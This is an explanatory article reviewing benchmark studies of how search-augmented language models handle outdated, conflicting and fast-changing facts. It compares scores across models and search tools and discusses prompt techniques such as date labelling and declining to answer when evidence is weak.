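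The paper describes the improvement as consistent, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 15 points between five and seven queries, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost ten between three and five. With 200 questions, changes of a few points could easily be chance, but drops this large probably aren't, and the paper doesn't explain them.

The choice of search tool made an even bigger difference. With OpenAI's own search service, GPT-5.2 scored 90.0%, 16 points more than with the shared tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82.0% with the shared tool but 40.0% with Anthropic's. The cause is unclear, because neither company's service had the five-query limit and neither company discloses how its service works. Claude's result is also hard to reconcile with the BBC study, in which the same model with its own search answered 95.7% of the English questions correctly, though those questions were multiple-choice.

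Aboah Boateng and colleagues found a smaller difference across five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On FreshQA, a set of 600 questions, many with answers that change, the models averaged 72.6% with their developers' search tools. They averaged 68.0% and 67.3% with two outside search providers, which cost less than a tenth as much.

### The same questions without the internet

A score with search means little unless the same model also takes the test without it. FreshQA keeps the same questions and updates the answers, so a model trained recently enough may know many of them already. Zhang and colleagues switched off the internet and gave several models both tests:

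| Model, without internet | FreshQA, all 600 questions | FreshQA, 154 fast-changing questions | LiveNewsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.3% | 46.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.2% | 47.4% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 42.9% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7% | 34.4% | 14.0% |

On FreshQA, the five older models averaged 56.4% without search and 72.6% with their developers' search tools, a gain of only 16 points. Gemini 3 Pro scored above 72.6% without any search. On LiveNewsBench, search added 40 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

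Models without search can still get some questions about new events right by guessing. For example, when asked which US agency had struck a dock in Venezuela, many correctly chose the CIA because of its history of covert operations. The questions in *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) require several steps as well as new facts. Even leading models answered fewer than half of the 800 questions with web tools and fewer than 11% without them.

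LiveNewsBench tests whether an agent can find out what happened last month, but not whether it would choose a new fact over an old one. The researchers excluded questions whose answers might change, so a page from the day of the event stays correct. The questions also state what to look for, whereas the indirect probes by Phukan and colleagues test whether an agent checks for changes that nobody mentioned.

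### Longer answers from 2026 models

Studies of longer answers to news questions find more errors than tests with short answers do. EBU (2025), a study by European broadcasters, found major accuracy problems, including outdated information, in 20% of AI assistants' answers.

*NewsBench* (2026) tested four chatbots from the spring of 2026 on 3,135 prompts about the news, with web search available. GPT-5.5 passed the factual accuracy check on 91.1% of the prompts, and Grok 4.3 on 57.1%. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and 41% of Claude Opus 4.7's contained at least one false claim, although Claude had the best sources on average. Some mistakes were about time, such as a market date off by one day or a year-to-date return confused with a twelve-month return. An answer fails if it contains even one false claim, so these figures aren't comparable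 with scores for one-fact questions.

### Values that change every day

Finance is a good subject for testing whether an agent finds the current value, because many of the answers change overnight. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains questions without dates, such as what a company's closing price was on the latest trading day. Each question comes with a small program that looks up the correct answer in a professional financial database, and the researchers rerun every program daily. The agents can't use that database and have to search the web.

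The test, published in October 2026, includes some of the newest models of any in this field:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.5% |
| Step 5 Preview | 74.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.9% |

The paper doesn't say how many questions these scores are based on. If it was about 110, the size of one day's set in the rest of the study, even the six-point gap between first and last place could be due to chance. The questions the researchers analysed in detail were all in Chinese and about Chinese, Hong Kong and US markets, so the results may not apply to news in English.

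The answers went out of date quickly. The researchers followed 109 questions from 14 to 16 September 2026, and the correct answer to 76 of them changed at least once. A system that repeated the previous day's correct answers would have gotten 66 questions wrong on the second day and 68 on the third.

The agents' answers also varied more than their overall scores did. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 57 of 85 questions correctly on 14 September and 57 again on 16 September, but it answered only 46 correctly both times. It got six questions right the first time and wrong the second even though the correct answer was the same, so changing facts can't explain all of the variation. One successful search is therefore weak evidence that the same agent will find the right answer next time.

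When the agents failed, they had usually run several searches and compared two or three pages, but the pages didn't match what the question asked for. For example, some Hong Kong shares go for days without a trade. Their latest trading session is the last day someone traded them, but agents reported the most recent day shown on a website, even though no shares had changed hands that day.

Other errors came from relying on a secondary source. For the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds, some agents copied 1.247% from a site that collects figures from elsewhere, while others found the official 1.2439%.

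A current value can also have an old date. The correct answer to a question about a Chinese bank deposit rate was 1.30% on all three days in September, but its date in the database was 15 January.

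## Answering when the retrieved documents come from different dates

The reader model has to work out when each retrieved claim was true and choose the one that holds at the time in the question. It can't just use the newest passage, because an old value can still be current and a new page can repeat outdated information. If no claim holds at that time, the model should decline to answer.

Suppose the reader receives all three of the original passages about Larkhaven's mayor on 5 December 2026:

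| Question | Claim that answers it | Suitable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the mayor? | Vasko took office on 3 March 2025 | Irene Vasko, as of March 2025 |
| Who was the mayor in 2016? | Brandt held the office from 2012 to 2018 | Ada Brandt |
| Who was the mayor in 2010? | None | The documents don't cover 2010 |

Naming Vasko as the current mayor is partly a guess. No passage shows that Vasko is still in office 21 months after taking the oath, but mayors usually serve for years and no later passage names anyone else. If the search returned only the 2021 passage, the same reasoning would lead the reader to the wrong answer, Oduya.

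### The harm from one outdated passage

Ouyang and colleagues built the HoH benchmark to measure how much outdated text harms answers. They compared the version of Wikipedia from 1 June 2024 with the version from 1 July, then repeated this every month until November. A program found the sentences that editors had changed. Many edits only improve the wording, so the researchers trained a small language model on 2,000 hand-checked sentence pairs to pick out changes of fact.

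Another language model wrote a question about each change, with the correct answer drawn from the new sentence and the outdated answer from the old one. If the fact changed again in a later month, the question stayed the same and the latest answer became the correct one. This produced 96,124 questions and a searchable collection of 219,463 documents, including old versions of the articles.

The researchers tested three open models on 10,000 of the questions. A correct answer scored 1 point, an admission of uncertainty scored 0, and a wrong or misleading answer scored −1, so a model's overall score is its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. In the results below, the model always received seven passages, one of which contained the correct answer. The "unhelpful" passages were on a similar subject but didn't answer the question.

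| The other six passages | Order | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six unhelpful | By relevance | 88.0 | 80.9 | 70.2 |
| One outdated, five unhelpful | By relevance | 63.9 | 49.2 | 33.4 |
| One outdated, five unhelpful | Newest first | 75.1 | 32.5 | −2.8 |
| One outdated, five unhelpful | Oldest first | 51.2 | 39.9 | 44.0 |

Replacing one unhelpful passage with an outdated one lowered the models' scores by 24 to 37 points when the passages were in order of relevance. Llama 70B's share of wrong answers rose from 4.6% to 15.9%. Qwen scored −2.8, lower than if it had answered "I don't know" every time.

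The paper's headline loss of at least 20% doesn't hold for every passage order. Llama 70B lost only about 15% with the newest passage first. Qwen did far better with the newest passage last, perhaps because it gave more weight to the final passage. Operators would therefore have to test passage order with their own models.

Every prompt included the current date, the date each document was last changed, and an instruction to prioritise the newest information. Applying this simple rule would have been enough to choose between the current and outdated passages, but the models often failed to do so.

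When the search found only the outdated version of a fact, the models gave more wrong answers than when it found neither version, and they gave them confidently. With neither version, they often responded that they didn't know. The date may have been little help, because the old version of an article could be just a month older than the new one.

Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether the models could tell which information was current. Llama 70B answered 93.2% of questions correctly when it judged both the current and the outdated information correctly, but only 24.7% when it misjudged both. When it identified the outdated information but failed to recognise the current information, 35.9% of its answers were still wrong.

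Better ranking wouldn't remove the need for this judgement. Without time decay, the top five results from HoH's search engine included an outdated document for 88% of questions. Time decay reduced this to 50%, but it also reduced the share of questions with a relevant document from 87% to 70%.

Apart from the age of the models, HoH's main limitation is that most of its outdated passages are earlier versions of the same articles, so they resemble the current text more closely than most old web pages would.

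### Newer text can mislead too

HoH's questions are about the present, so the older version of a fact is always the wrong one. For a question about 2016, the misleading passage may be newer than the correct one. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested both cases with questions such as who led a country or company and which club an athlete played for.

GPT-4o wrote a paragraph about the right subject in the wrong period, and the researchers gave it to each model with the question. No other passage contained the correct answer, so the model had to ignore the paragraph and rely on its training. These are the percentages of exact matches with and without the paragraph:

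| Model | Past, no paragraph | Past, newer paragraph | Present, no paragraph | Present, older paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.0 | 57.3 | 70.5 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 61.2 | 68.5 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55.5 | 26.6 | 54.7 | 38.8 |
| Phi-4 | 47.8 | 10.0 | 51.0 | 42.7 |

For every model in the table except Llama, newer text hurt answers about the past more than older text hurt answers about the present. Instructing a model to prefer the newest information would make errors on questions about the past more likely.

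These models are also old, and a real search would often return a correct passage alongside the misleading one. Still, the experiment is a good imitation of a search that returns a passage about the right office but the wrong term.

### Questions that make search results conflict

Real search results contain more than old and new versions of one sentence. In *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 254 questions for which Google returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. They revised each question until several models repeatedly failed to answer it. GPT-5 with search correctly answered 63.8% of all 254 questions and 43.2% of the 111 hardest.

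The questions are difficult for people as well. Five language-technology researchers who hadn't written any of the questions tried a sample of 50, using Google and spending up to 15 minutes on each. They averaged 38.8%, and the best scored 64%. We can learn little from these figures about how often models fail on ordinary questions, because these questions were chosen for their difficulty.

OpenAI's o3, with search, answered 39.2% of the test's questions whose answers never change but only 17.2% of those whose answers usually change within a year. GPT-4.1 scored 20.5% with search and 48.0% when it received only the page with the answer. Because its score rose but it still failed about half of the questions, poor search results and poor reading both contributed to its errors.

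### Finding the step that failed

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, separated these causes with newer models. They took 144 questions about fast-changing facts from three existing tests: 49 from FreshQA, 31 from InfoDeepSeek and 64 from SealQA. They named their collection of tests and tools TREK. These are some of the results at high reasoning effort:

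| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 17.4% |

Search helped every model, though it barely helped Gemma. GPT-5.4 scored high without search, probably in part because its training data run to August 2025 and most of the questions concern 2025 or earlier.

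The researchers then examined the errors of the two best models. They ran two checks on each wrong answer:

1. **Did the search find the evidence?** A program looks for the gold pages among the search results. If any are missing, a language model looks for the same information on the other pages. If it isn't there, the language model judges whether the search queries were suitable. Poor queries count as a failure before retrieval, and suitable ones as a failure of retrieval.
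2. **Could the model use the evidence?** The tested model answers again from the gold pages alone. A wrong answer counts as a failure of interpretation. If the answer is right, the model tries again with the gold pages and everything the original search returned. If it is now wrong, the cause is distraction.

Reading failures (interpretation or distraction) occurred in 88.9% of the GPT-5.4 errors and all of the Gemini errors. Retrieval failures (poor queries or missing evidence) occurred in 27.8% and 23.1%, respectively. These percentages overlap because some errors involved both kinds of failure. Most of the reading failures came from distraction, although interpretation failures became more common on the harder tests.

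These percentages are based on only 18 wrong answers from GPT-5.4 and 26 from Gemini. The original grading had marked 43 and 51 as wrong. Before assigning causes, the researchers excluded cases where the reference answer or the grading was at fault, which probably explains the difference.

Many of the test's reference answers were out of date. Of the errors in its labels, 76% arose because the correct answer had changed, and another 10% because a page marked as evidence no longer supported the answer. GPT-5.4's real accuracy could therefore be well above the measured 70.1%.

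The diagnosis has weaknesses too. A page counts as found if its address appears in the search results, even if the model never opened it. The distraction label depends on a single rerun, and search agents can answer the same question differently on different days. Human reviewers agreed closely with the assigned causes, but they checked the same reruns instead of repeating them.

### When the newest page is wrong

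In HoH and in LongSeal, a version of SealQA with fixed documents, almost all the misleading documents are older than the right one. A program could therefore pass both tests by choosing the newest document, without comparing the claims.

They therefore made a harder test from the same 144 questions. Each question came with its gold pages and up to 20 misleading documents of four kinds:

- **Outdated pages** contain an answer that was once correct.
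- **Near misses** answer a slightly different question and are often newer than the gold page. For a question about who has won Album of the Year most often, one such page names Taylor Swift, who holds the record only among artists.
- **Republished pages** contain old claims under a new date, like the Larkhaven bridge story after a move to a new website.
- **Invented pages** are copies of gold pages in which a language model has changed the answer.

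| Documents beside the gold pages | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| Outdated pages and near misses | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| All four kinds, with web addresses | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| All four kinds, without web addresses | 34.0% | 34.7% |

Outdated pages alone lowered each model's share of correct answers by about six percentage points. In HoH, a single outdated passage had lowered Llama 70B's share by 13 points. The two tests use different questions, but newer models seem to handle old text better. They did much worse with a mixture of misleading documents. The number of outdated pages and the position of the gold page made no clear difference, so the drop probably comes from the kind of text rather than its quantity.

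The models relied heavily on dates and web addresses. Swapping the dates of gold and outdated pages without changing their text lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. Swapping the web addresses of gold pages with those of republished or invented pages lowered it by 23.6 points.

The last two rows of the table are hard to apply to ordinary searches because of the invented pages. Their addresses, such as "totally-real-news.info", were obviously suspicious, and few searches return five false copies of the right page. Near misses and republished pages are much more common. A search for Larkhaven's mayor could easily return a 2026 article about the leader of the town council.

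### Why two studies blame different steps

TREK's diagnosis seems to contradict the BBC news study, in which Suzgun and colleagues attributed 71.5% of errors to retrieval. Several differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy.

One difference between the BBC study and TREK is how they classify errors. The judges in the BBC study gave each error a single label, and they counted an answer based on a similar source with different details as a retrieval error. TREK counts the same mistake as distraction if the right page was also among the results. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if all those BBC errors were counted as distraction, the search would still have found nothing useful in 38.8% of cases. If TREK had given each error one label and always chosen retrieval over reading, retrieval would still account for no more than 28% of errors.

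The questions differ more fundamentally. The BBC questions asked for details from that day's news, which might appear in only a few articles. If a search misses those articles, the model has no source for the answer. TREK's questions concern facts that change, so the web contains many old answers as well as the current one. SealQA deliberately chose questions that produce conflicting results, and its questions accounted for 57 of the 94 answers that TREK's graders marked wrong. Such questions would be likely to produce a high rate of distraction.

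The BBC figures also include weaker models. GPT-4o mini, the oldest and smallest of the six chatbots, made about 43% of all the errors. TREK diagnosed only two strong models, both at high reasoning effort. Its questions were all in English, whereas five of the six BBC services publish in other languages.

The search tool may matter most. Hu and colleagues ran two models with several tools:

| Search tool | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.8-27B |
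|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 16.7% |
| DuckDuckGo | 36.1% | 31.9% |
| Tavily | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Anthropic's | 43.1% | 47.2% |
| OpenAI's | 70.1% | 42.4% |

The finding that reading is the main problem comes from tests with only one search service. Both models the researchers diagnosed used OpenAI's search, because Gemini's own tool doesn't reveal its results. GPT-5.4 did best with OpenAI's search, and did worse with three of the other tools than with no search at all. Retrieval could cause a larger share of the errors with another tool, but the researchers didn't diagnose those runs.

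Both studies are probably right about their own questions. If only one local paper reports that Vasko has resigned, the main risk is that the search will miss the report. If the search finds it among dozens of older articles about Mayor Vasko, the model is more likely to go wrong by basing its answer on the older articles. Operators can check which problem is more common in their own systems by rerunning a sample of the questions answered wrongly, this time giving the model only the right documents.

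### Instructions for the answering step

A system can reduce these errors by giving the reader dates and instructions for using them. For the resident's question, the prompt would include the current date, 5 December 2026, and the publication date of each passage. It would ask who held the office on 5 December, rather than for the newest information. It would also instruct the reader to give the date of its evidence and to decline to answer if the passages don't settle the question.

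**Stating today's date** in the prompt goes back at least to FreshPrompt, a 2023 method from the FreshQA team for putting Google results into a prompt. HoH followed that team in giving models the current date and the documents' dates. Its results show that stating the date isn't enough, but because every prompt included it, they don't show how much worse the models would have done without it.

Later results for FreshPrompt are mixed. When Pham and colleagues used it on their difficult questions, Qwen3-235B rose from 4.3% to 11.4%, but DeepSeek-R1 fell from 22.4% to 11.0%. DeepSeek-R1 gained slightly on fast-changing questions and lost heavily on those whose answers never change. GPT-4.1 dropped from 15.0% to 14.6% with FreshPrompt but rose to 20.5% with ChatGPT's built-in search. These experiments tested the search results and the prompt together, so they can't isolate the effect of the dates.

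**Labeling each passage with its date** can help a model avoid answering from the wrong period. When Zhu and colleagues removed the dates from the misleading paragraphs in their questions about the past, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 57.3% to 45.9%, and the share of its answers copied from the wrong period rose from 14.6% to 39.6%. For Llama 3.1 70B, that share rose from 3.0% to 21.3%.

The experiment with swapped dates showed that a wrong label can do harm. If a page has both a publication date and a modification date, the prompt should include both and label each one. It should label an undated passage as undated rather than give its crawl date.

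Some passages give only a vague date, such as "a few years after the war". After the search, *DeFuzzRAG* (Chen, Chen and Chen, 2026) uses a small language model to turn such phrases into ranges of years. It then removes passages whose range doesn't overlap the period in the question, and fetches more if too few remain.

The test used 1,000 Wikipedia passages in which GPT-4o had replaced exact dates with vague ones. This lowered the embedding model MPNet's Hit@5 from 79.1% to 67.1%. The added step, using the model OpenChat 3.5, raised Hit@5 on the vague passages to 78.7% but increased the time per question from 0.67 to 2.56 seconds. A better retriever could have achieved much of this gain, since the embedding model BGE reached 74.3% without the extra step. The test measured only retrieval, so it doesn't show how much the answers would improve.

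The estimated date ranges can be far too wide. One passage retrieved for a question about the Cold War before 1975 compared Cold War alliances with those of the Napoleonic era. The program dated the passage from 1799 to 1991 and kept it.

Asking the model for the value that was valid at the target time works for questions about both 2016 and the present, whereas telling it to use the newest source works only for the present. The first instruction also avoids adding to the preference for newer dates that some language models show when they rank passages. TREK's prompts for FreshQA and SealQA used a version of it, telling the model to answer as of a given year and to interpret words such as "latest" accordingly. Because those prompts always included the instruction, the scores don't measure its benefit.

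Hu and colleagues had the model list each document's answer, evidence, date and source, then compare the entries, but this didn't reliably help. With outdated pages, GPT-5.4 mini scored 64.6% without the list and 62.5% with it. With all four kinds of misleading documents and their web addresses, its score fell from 43.1% without the list to 35.4% with it.

Checking each document before answering helped when some of the documents were false. A model first removes documents that are irrelevant, unreliable or don't meet the question's conditions. With all four kinds of misleading documents present, this step raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 43.1% to 57.6% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 43.1% to 59.0%. It lowered both models' scores by about three points when the only misleading documents were outdated pages and near misses. The extra step therefore makes more sense for the open web than for a company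 archive whose documents are old but genuine.

**An answer should include the date of its evidence, not just the date of the question.** "As of 5 December 2026, the mayor is Irene Vasko" is misleading if the latest source is from March 2025. A better answer is that Vasko took office on 3 March 2025 and that the search found no later change. HoH and TREK grade only the answer, so their results don't show whether including evidence dates makes models more accurate. The dates mainly let the resident see how old the evidence is.

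**Decline when the evidence is too weak.** If $p$ is the chance that an answer is right and a wrong answer costs $c$ points, the expected score for answering is

$$p-c\,(1-p)$$

A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses $c$ points, and declining scores 0, so the model should answer only if its probability of being correct, $p$, is greater than $c/(1+c)$. In HoH, $c$ is 1, so the threshold is 50%. If a wrong answer loses three points, the threshold rises to 75%.

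Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. Zhu and colleagues asked about dates too early to have an answer, such as who a company's chief executive was before the company existed, and about dates in 2050. GPT-4o correctly answered "Unknown" to at least 98% of each kind of question. Llama 3 8B did so for 62% of the questions about early dates but only 2% of those about 2050, while Phi-4 did so for 22% of the early ones and 96% of those about 2050.

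Declining to answer is easy for those dates because no correct answer exists. It is much harder when a passage gives a plausible answer that may be out of date, and HoH suggests that models are most likely to be confidently wrong here. One safeguard is to compare the age of the evidence with how long such facts usually stay true. If the search finds only the 2021 passage, the reader has a five-year-old statement about an office that changes hands every six or seven years. It should report that Oduya was mayor in June 2021 and search again before naming the current mayor.
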